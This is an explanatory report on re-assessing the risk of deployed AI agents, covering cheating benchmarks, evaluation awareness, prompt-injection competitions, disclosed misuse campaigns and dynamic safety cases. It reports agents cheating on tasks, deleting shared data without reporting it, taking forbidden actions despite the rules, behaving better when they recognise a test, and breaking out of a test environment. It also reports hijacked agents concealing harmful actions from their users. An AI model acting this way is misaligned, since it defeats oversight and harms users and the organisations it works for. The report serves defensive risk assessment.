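In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison covering 17 benchmarks. It gives some idea of what can happen when a company replaces the model behind its agent. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

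| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the gap between 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, two models from the same developer, is large enough to matter. A company might regard a switch from Neon to Flash as a routine change of supplier settings, even though cheating was nearly eight times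 as common with Flash.

This strongly supports treating a new model as a trigger and running the full test suite before it goes live. Old logs can't replace those tests, because a new model reproduced none of the logged episodes in the AGENT-RISK experiments. The percentages don't apply directly to a procurement agent, whose work may offer fewer or different opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also prevents customers from checking how closely the scenarios resemble their own work. A model's results can also differ between tests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, but its result on dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) was 30.7%.

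Jia and colleagues found a similar spread with older models. On average across their scenarios, less than 10% of episodes were unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more than 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. They also ran each scenario with two sets of instructions. One told the agent that it was trusted to work independently, and the other stressed that actions outside normal operations were forbidden. The stricter instructions made most models safer, but they helped much less when the danger came from misleading information. An employee who softens a stern sentence in an agent's instructions may therefore change how risky the agent is, as people who want to test every edit have argued.

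### Whether agents behave differently in tests

A test is a poor guide if the agent can tell that it is a test and behaves better because of it. Suppose that an agent recognises a share *r* of its test episodes and does no harm in any of those, but otherwise behaves as it would at work. Then

harm rate in tests = (1 − r) × harm rate in use

If the agent recognises 80% of the tests and does no harm in those, but does harm in 5% of its real episodes, the measured harm rate will be 1%. Running more tests won't reveal the error. For this agent, 300 clean runs would put the upper bound on the real harm rate at about 5%, not 1%.

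Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records of tests and of real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on records of agents than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for anyone who tests agents.

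Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the model directly. The wording of an agent's instructions can also affect its behaviour. In the AGENT-RISK experiments, agents triggered a gate more often after their instructions mentioned it. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests, but a 2025 result can't show by how much.

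Tests can also bring out worse behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the leading models evaluated by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. AISI counted actions as cheating if they went outside the permitted scope or broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI found these cases by having a second model read the full record of each run. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the second model may have missed some cases.

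It is hard to know what a company should infer from this. An agent that cheats in a hacking exercise might be treating it as a game and still respect a real payment limit, or it might make an exception to that limit too. At least one test has itself led to real harm. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

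Cheating can also make an agent look more capable than it is. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the setting the test is meant to imitate. For example, if testers left a file of correct payments in a folder the procurement agent can read, the agent would find every duplicate invoice in the test but miss them in actual use. Testers usually study failed runs, but contaminated runs pass, so testers need to read some of the passing runs too.

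All of this weakens assessment before release and the testing of every change, since both depend on tests. It matters less for scoring real actions or limiting authority, although an agent that can recognise a test might also learn to recognise a monitor. Building tests from real work partly addresses the problem. A company can also compare how often the agent does something common and harmless in tests and in real work. If version 2 asks an employee for help with 12% of test invoices but only 4% of similar real ones, it is treating the two differently, and the company should trust its other test results less.

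### What the tests leave out

Even an agent that treats a test exactly like real work can pass because nobody thought of the right test. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for such gaps in three published collections of safety tests. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user's request could set off, and ways in which each could go wrong. For example, the agent might find two matching contacts and choose one without asking.
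2. The model turns these into specific cases with different users, some of whom leave more decisions to the agent than others. The cases don't rely on a malicious user.
3. The researchers turn the existing tests into a short list of safety rules that would prevent the failures in those tests.
4. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the new cases that are still unsafe. Any case that remains unsafe after the last rule counts as uncovered.

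In one uncovered case, the user wanted the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another, forwarded conversation, which could have been malicious. The agent took every step in the right order, but a procurement agent that made this mistake might send the money to a thief.

With three small, older models, existing tests left between 5.6% and 78% of unsafe patterns uncovered across 12 environments, such as email, travel and online shopping. Newer models did better in the five environments where Chen and colleagues tried them. The uncovered share was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3 32B. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tests leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but the average for GPT-5 was only about 9%.

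The email tests and the rules drawn from them were meant to represent what the existing tests cover, yet 9.8% of new email cases were uncovered for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3 32B. Some of the measured gap must therefore come from how well each model applies a rule to a new situation. The measure may also undercount gaps, because a case drops out as soon as one rerun looks safe. If an agent goes wrong in 90% of runs whatever the rules, the case has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten reruns. None of these percentages is a rate of harm in use, because SafeAudit looks for cases likely to go wrong.

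The finding is still a problem for anyone who would approve an agent because it passed a standard benchmark. It is less of a problem if the company keeps adding tests, and SafeAudit can do that with fairly few resources. In the environments where the researchers varied the number of new cases from 10 to 100, the uncovered share rose and then levelled off, so a modest number of extra cases may find much of what the method can find. The method will miss any case that the language model in the first step can't generate, just as human threat modelling misses threats that people don't think of.

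### When judges disagree

Jia and colleagues had four language models judge whether each test episode was safe, and most pairs agreed at a rate above 0.85. The judges also agreed, at 0.81 to 0.85, with a simple program that recorded whether the agent had used a forbidden tool. So the broad ranking of models doesn't depend on the choice of judge. But the judges could agree and still be wrong, because models can make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios, played the attacker and served as the main judge, so its assumptions could have influenced all three.

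Agreement of 0.85 is good enough to tell a model that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 80% of the time. It is much less useful for a procurement agent that rarely does harm. If 1% of episodes are harmful and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 6%. If a new version doubles the true rate to 2%, the measured rate rises only to about 6.9%, and a company could easily dismiss that as noise.

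Replacing the judge can also make an agent seem to have changed when it hasn't. When Chen and colleagues replaced their usual judge with GPT-4.1, the uncovered share for one agent fell from 56.4% to 45.8% on email tasks but rose from 37.8% to 43.6% on banking tasks. No single correction would have fixed both. A company that replaces its judge should therefore rescore the baseline's old episodes with the new one before comparing versions of the agent.

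For some harms, a program like VERA's verifier can replace the judge. But Jia and colleagues found that failures of supervision, such as ignoring a request to stop, often involved no forbidden tool, so their own program missed cases that the judges caught. It makes sense to use a program where a fixed rule is enough and judges for the rest.

### Reports from ordinary use

Almost everything above comes from simulations or from tasks that researchers designed to go wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* instead collects complaints that people have posted publicly about their agents. A language model sorted the 3,607 incidents in the published set, and nobody has verified that they happened as described.

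Overeagerness was the most common label, appearing on 43.4% of the reports. Destructive actions appeared on 17.2% and reward hacking on 6.0%, and one report could have several labels. About four in five rated incidents did little or no lasting damage, but the model rated 121 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or couldn't be undone.

These reports can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many episodes went well. They also over-represent programmers, who post on the sites the project searched, and obvious failures, since people notice a deleted folder more readily than a cleverly faked test result. But they suggest that a company shouldn't choose a model by its cheating score alone, because users complain about overeagerness seven times as often as about cheating. The company can get better figures for its own agent, since its logs also include the episodes in which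 nothing went wrong.

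## What deliberate misuse does to a risk estimate

The people who posted those complaints hadn't wanted their agents to go wrong, but someone who deliberately misuses an agent wants the harm and will try another approach if the first one fails. Although a company's logs are a good guide to how often version 2 of the procurement agent pays an invoice twice, they are a poor guide to how often a thief will succeed, even if a few thieves have already tried and failed.

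### Four kinds of misuse

| Kind of misuse | Example | Who can best assess it | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gives an agent a harmful goal | An employee asks the agent to write a convincing false invoice. | The deployer and the model's developer | Requests, refusals and tool calls, but not what the user does with the result |
| An insider exploits the agent's permissions | A clerk adds a friend's company to the list of approved suppliers and lets the agent pay it. | The deployer | Changes to instructions and permissions, and who asked for each payment, unless the insider can alter the logs |
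| An outsider hijacks the agent | A supplier hides instructions in a contract. | The deployer, with help from the model's developer | Incoming text and the actions that follow it, but not the attacker's practice runs elsewhere |
| An attacker runs agents of their own | Hostile agents pose as suppliers and send version 3 thousands of messages. | The organisations under attack and the provider of the attacker's model | Targets can see the traffic. The provider can see the requests, unless the attacker runs a downloaded model. |

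One employee could fit either of the first two rows, but each row needs a different test. The user with a harmful goal needs the agent to agree to something it should refuse, so the company can test how often it refuses. The clerk's request is ordinary because paying an approved supplier is the agent's job, so even a model that refused every improper request would pay. In that case, the company has to check who may edit the supplier list and whether anyone reviews the edits.

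Evidence about insiders is also the hardest to find. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* notes that an insider with access to an agent's configuration can get round defences built against outsiders, for instance by switching off the agent's logs. But the survey mostly covers accidental weaknesses, and the public reports of misuse described below are mainly about outsiders.

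### Why accident rates don't carry over to attackers

Accidents happen in the situations the agent meets in its work, but an attacker can look for the weakest point. Suppose outside text can reach version 3 in ten ways, and hidden instructions work 2% of the time through scanned attachments and 0.01% of the time through each of the other nine. If 200 attacks were spread evenly across all ten, the chance that at least one worked would be about 34%. If an attacker knew about the weakness and sent all 200 through attachments, the chance would be 98%.

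Attackers can also repeat themselves. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works on average once in 200 tries has about a 99% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries. A company that tested the attack 100 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no successes.

The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose instead that each failed try has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker, whom the company then blocks. The chance of a success before the block is

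p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With *p* at 0.5% and *d* at 2%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 20%, however many times they are willing to try. So a company can greatly reduce the risk by noticing failed attempts, even if it can't make the agent harder to fool. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can come back under another name. Using five identities in turn would raise the chance to about 67%, which is a reason to make registering as a supplier take time and some effort.

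### A competition to hijack agents

The best public measurements of persistent attack come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition, with a $40,000 prize pool, that Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government's AI standards centre (CAISI) and several developers.

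The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent was partway through ordinary work with office tools, software or a computer screen. A participant could write one piece of text that the agent would read next, such as part of an email or web page. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in its final reply to the user.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with at least one success against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

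About 0.5% of attempts on Opus succeeded, or one in 200, but the attempts were far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 of them across 37 scored scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every scenario had been equally weak and had drawn equal effort, roughly seven would have had no successful attacks. Instead, 24 had none, and all the successes came from the other 13. An attacker facing one of the 24 might have kept trying for a long time without success. But attackers can often choose their scenario, and then the weakest scenario matters more than the average.

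Attempts also stop being independent after the first success. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had worked on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker who has found wording that works therefore no longer faces odds of one in 200. Some attacks also worked on other models, so a company can't count on being safe because its model is unusual. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus. One template, submitted by a single participant with small variations, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

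The published rates leave out harmful actions that the agent later revealed. For Opus, only about 24% of harmful actions also met the conditions on the final reply, so the full rate of harmful actions was about 2% of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full rate was about 16%. A company should use these larger numbers if the action is an irreversible payment, since disclosing it afterwards doesn't recover the money.

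Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A dishonest supplier would know much less. However, the bound covers only attacks with a single chance to influence the agent. Version 3 exchanges messages with suppliers' agents, so an attacker could adapt to its replies. The bound also applies to the success rate per attempt, but a company's risk depends just as much on the number of attempts. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and newer models have since replaced many of them.

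### Harmful requests from users

AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues released in 2024, tests how agents respond to users who want to cause harm, whereas the user in the competition was innocent. Its 110 malicious tasks span 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. It scores whether an agent refuses and, if the agent complies, whether it can complete all the steps. Leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks without being tricked. A simple, reusable prompt template made them comply more often and left their skills largely intact.

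In the more recent VERA experiments, described earlier, attackers posing as users succeeded in about nine runs in ten. They could reword a refused request, so the figure doesn't show that agents have become more likely to comply since 2024. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan contest, describes a user who persuaded a medical assistant to open another patient's records. The user had no right to see them, but the agent had access, so this case also involves permissions.

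A refusal rate measures responses to a fixed request, but real users can lie about what they want. The operators of the espionage campaign described below told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In some fields, even an honest description does little to show whether a request will lead to harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research on toxins that could have led to either painkillers or weapons, and the company concluded that software classifying requests by their content can't both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. It wants to offer such abilities only to users it has checked. A deployer can assess requests more easily because it knows who its employees are and roughly what their jobs require.

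### What developers have disclosed

Developers' reports of misuse add scenarios a company might not have imagined, but they do not measure how often misuse happens. They cover only what a developer noticed and chose to publish, and Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people mainly chose targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The model also made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the operators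 had to check its results.

Before this case, a deployer could reasonably have treated AI as a source of advice for human hackers, but afterwards it had to consider an agent that carries out most of an attack. Anthropic improved the software that flags harmful cyber requests and began building ways to detect autonomous attacks early. The shift to such attacks was not yet general. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that in the last quarter of 2025 attackers were using AI to be more productive in research, deception and writing malicious software.

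In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over the year to March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of this rise. The score ranks accounts for attention but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't be used as the probability in one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

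The study's findings about warning signs are more useful. The espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used about 30 attack techniques, no more than many medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let an agent chain those techniques together by itself. ATT&CK, MITRE's standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques, has no entry for this kind of automated chaining. A company could therefore have a defence against each technique in the catalogue and still not be ready for an agent that uses them in quick succession.

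Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how agents and their keys had become targets. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted instructions in a sandbox that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and so obtained the sandbox's credentials, including working keys to several providers' models. The group then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but didn't get it.

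Testing every change can give attackers another way in. Suppose the company tests version 3 on copies of real emails, in a sandbox that holds a real payment key because that was easier to set up. An outsider can then attack the test system by sending an email, and nobody is watching that system for fraud. The list of entry points should include the sandbox, and the sandbox's keys should work only on fake accounts.

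Thieves also used stolen keys as cover. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, mixing the attack traffic with the owners' own, and got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. A deployer's scenarios should therefore include one in which its own account appears to be attacking someone else.

By November 2026, attacks with autonomous agents were no longer rare. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the attackers' software exploits the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more targets. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google in which attackers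 used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

Deliberate misuse mostly changes *n*, the number of tries, in a risk estimate. A small company may once have been safe because robbing it wasn't worth a skilled person's time, but an agent's time is much cheaper. CISA recommends ordinary security measures, such as installing updates promptly, granting minimal permissions and keeping logs where an intruder can't reach them, along with watching for sudden bursts of activity.

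### Harm split across steps, accounts and agents

The espionage group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate agents, and every job looked legitimate by itself. It also saved its progress between sessions, so an attack could resume days later. Anthropic detected the group because the activity was so sustained.

A fraud with less at stake can look even more innocent. Anthropic found that a company in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps that promised users real matches. The apps' standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges to users. Over two weeks, the personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Someone looking at the whole operation was far more likely to recognise the fraud than someone reading one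 chat.

Attackers split work across accounts for the same reason. In an operation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak to train other models on Claude's answers. Each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day, which a legitimate automated customer might also send. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group.

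The accumulated risk scores described earlier follow one agent from loop to loop. To catch harm that someone has split into parts, a monitor must also group activity by the person behind it, by shared payment details or network addresses, and by target. When one agent delegates work to another, the record should include the original request and who made it. Otherwise, the second agent's monitor sees only a reasonable subtask.

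A monitor that connects more activity also raises more false alarms. Suppose a fraud takes three steps: looking up a dormant supplier, asking for its old contracts and drafting a letter about new bank details. In any week, 10% of employees have an innocent reason for each step. If the reasons are independent, one employee in 1,000 will take all three steps in the same week. A monitor that connects steps taken over 13 weeks would flag 41% of employees, unless it also required all three steps to concern the same supplier. Even then, a few honest employees would trigger it by reviving an old contract, and someone would have to ask them about it.

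Continuous risk assessment also needs records. One platform in Anthropic's report gave researchers covert access to several companies' models and hid the content of their requests by sending them through a service that kept no data. There are good privacy reasons for such services, but a provider that deletes every conversation can't connect requests made on different days. A deployer could keep a short record of each action, its target and the person who asked for it, and delete the full text sooner.

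### Keeping a misuse assessment current

The risk of misuse can rise even when the deployer has changed nothing. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete simulated network break-ins from start to finish. Releasing a model like these gives attackers better tools, but it wouldn't set off any trigger tied to the deployer's own agent. The deployer needs a separate trigger for major advances in what other people's models can do.

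A new model can also lower the risk. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sample of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Reusing old attacks, a problem noted earlier, may explain part of that drop.

New attack reports are the easiest source of updates to the risk estimate. For each one, the company can check whether someone could do the same to its agent, try a harmless imitation in the sandbox and add a scenario if it works. This depends on earlier victims reporting attacks. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary practices that cover reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The FBI also wants to make reporting intrusions simpler and faster (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

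A fast response matters more against attackers than against accidents. If a published attack works on version 3 half the time, an attacker has a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries and a 97% chance within five, so a fix that takes a week may be little better than one that takes a month. It helps more to suspend the payment tool within an hour and repair the agent afterwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "time to contain" as a standard measure, and a company can find its own figure by staging a drill.

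Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them. After it shut out the covert research platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. An assessment that lists a banned account as a closed risk can therefore be out of date within days. The disclosures don't include a consistent measure of the time from discovery to a lasting fix, so developers are hard to compare.

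Red-teaming also has to be repeated, because attackers learn from each other and defenders train their models against known attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026 and a newer contest with prizes for hijacking agents as people actually use them. Each round is meant to have new scenarios. A company that wants to track trends across its own exercises should also keep some scenarios unchanged, as it would when testing new versions of its agent.

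A risk estimate should also record how much effort testers needed for their first successful attack. If two testers got the agent to approve a false invoice after six hours, a finance director can compare that effort with what a thief would gain, and with the result of the same exercise three months later. Reporting only that the agent resisted 98% of attacks is of little use to the director because it leaves out the effort.

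### How much of an attack one company can see

Critics of this kind of assessment object that a deployer sees only its own part of an attack. A company that receives one odd email, for example, is unlikely to know whether it is a mistake or the first of many. Developers see much more but concede that their view is also partial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages. The covert research platform did this automatically, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

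The objection is stronger against estimates of how often attacks will come than against estimates of what happens once they do, which the company can test itself. Suppose the chance of a determined attack on version 3 this year could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. If such an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the yearly chance of a loss is between 0.2% and 10%, which is too wide a range to be much use to an insurer. But if a telephone check on new bank details cuts the success rate to 2%, both ends of the range fall by a factor of ten. The company can therefore tell that the check is worth having without knowing how likely an attack is. It can also cap the loss with the payment limits described earlier.

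This reply doesn't address harm to other people. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers. If someone hijacked version 3 and used it to send false messages to suppliers, the company might lose nothing, and an assessment that counted only the company's losses would rate the scenario as minor. The company can correct for this by listing what an attacker could do to its suppliers with the agent's access, and by agreeing with the suppliers in advance whom to call.

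## How re-assessment fits into development and operation

Most of the methods described so far need somebody to notice that a trigger has occurred, find the old evidence and decide whether the agent may continue. Likewise, a list of people to call after an attack is useful only if somebody keeps it up to date and has the authority to suspend the agent. Companies are still working out how to make these arrangements, and so far they get little help from the law.

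### The procurement agent from design to retirement

The stages and roles below are examples. A small company might give one person several roles, but whoever wants the agent most shouldn't be the only one who approves it.

| Stage | What the company assesses | Who decides | Record | What would halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the job needs an agent, and what the worst scenarios would cost | Finance director | Approved goal, scenarios and permissions | A possible loss that the company could neither survive nor cap |
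| Building and testing | Whether the agent does harm in a sandbox, with and without attackers | Lead engineer, with a tester from another team | Versions and all test results, including failures | A harmful payment that nobody can explain |
| Approval | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Finance director, after hearing the security lead's objections | Signed baseline and any conditions | An unmet condition, such as a tested way to suspend payments |
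| Limited release | Whether real work resembles the tests | Finance manager | Each payment and the result of checking it | Too many harmful payments, or behaviour unlike that in the tests |
| Full operation | Whether the reasons for approval still hold | The agent's named owner | Logs, changes, alarms and incidents | A trigger that nobody has dealt with by its deadline |
| Retirement | Whether the agent can still act, and who depends on it | Owner and security lead | Proof that its keys no longer work, and an archive of its logs | A working key or an unfinished payment |

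It is easiest to decide against using an agent for a task at the design stage. For example, an ordinary program that matches invoices to orders might handle most payments, leaving the agent to read the unusual ones and suggest what to do. The company should also decide then how it would pay suppliers without the agent, because a manager who has no alternative will find it hard to suspend the agent later.

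The building stage has its own risks. Zhao and colleagues mention a software provider that separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data. Companies that train models face the same problem on a larger scale. AISI, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warned that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

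The payment limit starts low in the limited release and rises if the results are good. Once the agent is in full operation, much of the re-assessment can be automated. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans at every deployment and on a schedule, along with regular attacks by human testers. It warns against recording weaknesses without checking that anyone has fixed them. For version 2, the owner could keep each finding open until the attack that revealed it fails on the repaired agent.

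An agent that nobody uses can still cause harm, but companies can easily neglect to retire it properly. Its payment key may still work, a task it scheduled may still run, and suppliers' agents may still send it invoices. A successor that imports its memory will also import any false bank details in it. The company should withdraw the keys first, then redirect the messages and inspect the memory before reusing any of it. Before reviving the agent a year later, the company should assess it as a new one, because the model and tools will probably have changed.

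### What each trigger reopens

The triggers developers set for themselves mostly determine when they must analyse a model again. A deployer also needs to know which parts of the assessment to redo, or every trigger will lead to either a full reassessment or a cursory one. The following table combines the methods discussed so far and is not a published standard.

| Trigger | Part of the assessment to reopen |
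|---|---|
| New tool | Scenarios in which the tool fails, misleads the agent or combines badly with another tool, and tests of every agent that uses it or receives its output |
| Wider permission | The size of possible losses, the limits and human checks that cap them, and how much more an attacker could gain |
| New model | All test results that depend on the agent's behaviour, the monitor's thresholds, and failures shared with other agents on the same model |
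| Changed goal | The description of events when all goes well, the scenarios that depart from it, the permissions the agent needs, and its legal classification |
| New agent to deal with | The control structure, the meaning of each message, and any model, memory or tool that the agents share |
| Incident or near-miss | The likelihood of that scenario and similar ones, and the controls that should have prevented it |
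| Elapsed time | Comparison with the baseline, new attack methods, changes that suppliers didn't announce, and whether employees still read the alarms |

One event can set off several triggers. When the company moves from version 2 to version 3, it adds new agents and gives outsiders a new way to reach the payment tool. If it also changes the model that week, it should test the system with both changes in place, because separate tests could miss a problem that occurs only when both are present.

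A trigger also needs a deadline and a default action if the deadline is missed. Suppose the company has ten working days to re-assess the agent after an incident. If nobody does so, the agent could automatically go back to version 1, which only drafts emails for an employee to check. Missing the deadline would then be inconvenient, but it wouldn't leave a risky agent running. The deadline has to be realistic, though, even when staff are on holiday, or the finance team will regularly have to approve payments by hand.

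### The records that make re-assessment possible

Suppose a supplier reports in June that it hasn't received any money since 3 April. The company would need five kinds of record to find out what happened and whether its assessment of the agent still holds.

- **An inventory of tools and versions.** It shows that the invoice-reading tool changed on 2 April. The inventory should cover the model, the instructions, the monitor and the other agents too, with the dates on which each version was in use.
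- **The approved goals.** These show whether the company ever meant the agent to pay accounts whose details had recently changed. Without them, nobody can tell a mistake by the agent from a mistake in its instructions.
- **Logs.** They identify the 46 other payments that relied on the new tool, provided that they record the result of each step as well as the final outcome.
- **Saved states.** Engineers can restore the agent's working environment from 3 April and see whether the old version of the tool would have read the invoice correctly.
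- **A register of incidents.** It shows that the same tool misread an account number in January, when an employee corrected it and thought no more about it.

Of these entries, a company is most likely to lack the January one, because no money went missing. That entry might also have prevented the later loss.

These records create risks too, because saved states may contain working keys and confidential contracts. The company should remove the keys and restrict access. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own logs, and neither should the engineers whose work the logs might call into question. Deleting old records saves money, but a company that keeps logs for only three months couldn't use them in December to investigate how a fraud began in July.

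### Dynamic safety cases

Somebody still has to explain why the records of what has happened justify letting the agent continue. In aviation and nuclear power, that explanation is often a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test results.

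An ordinary safety case suits a system that stays the same. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that aircraft software is frozen after certification, but a supplier can update an AI model outside its owner's control. They credit Cârlan and colleagues (2024) with a solution, the dynamic safety case, which links the claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software flags the claim that depends on it, and people revise the argument or restrict the system.

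For version 2, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to approve payments of up to £1,000. An illustrative safety case could rest on these premises:

| Premise | Measurement | Result that would flag the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent is the one the company approved | Daily comparison with the inventory | Any difference |
| At most 1% of payments are harmful | An employee checks 50 random payments a week | Five or more harmful payments among the last 200 checked |
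| An employee confirms every new bank account by telephone | Comparison of call records with changed accounts | A payment to a new account without a call |
| Staff would notice a fraud within ten working days | A staged fraud every quarter | Nobody notices it in time |

If exactly 1% of payments are harmful, a sample of 200 will reach the limit of five harmful payments about 5% of the time, which is a false alarm. If the rate rises to 3%, the sample will reach the limit about 72% of the time. A lower limit would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms.

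Unlike a list of triggers, a safety case shows which conclusions a failed premise affects. If employees stop making the telephone calls, the company can no longer rely on its estimate of losses from fraud. Its conclusion that the agent keeps contracts confidential may still hold, so the agent could keep reading contracts while someone gets the calls restarted.

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To use it, a company shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, that the indicators are within their limits, and that someone approved the revised case. The second condition is too easy to meet if "significantly" has its statistical meaning. As calculated earlier, a company needs thousands of runs to detect even a doubling of a 1% harm rate, so the fewer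 tests it runs, the more likely it is to miss an increase and pass the update. It would be better to require evidence that the harm rate has risen by no more than a stated amount, as Lee and colleagues do in another of their patterns.

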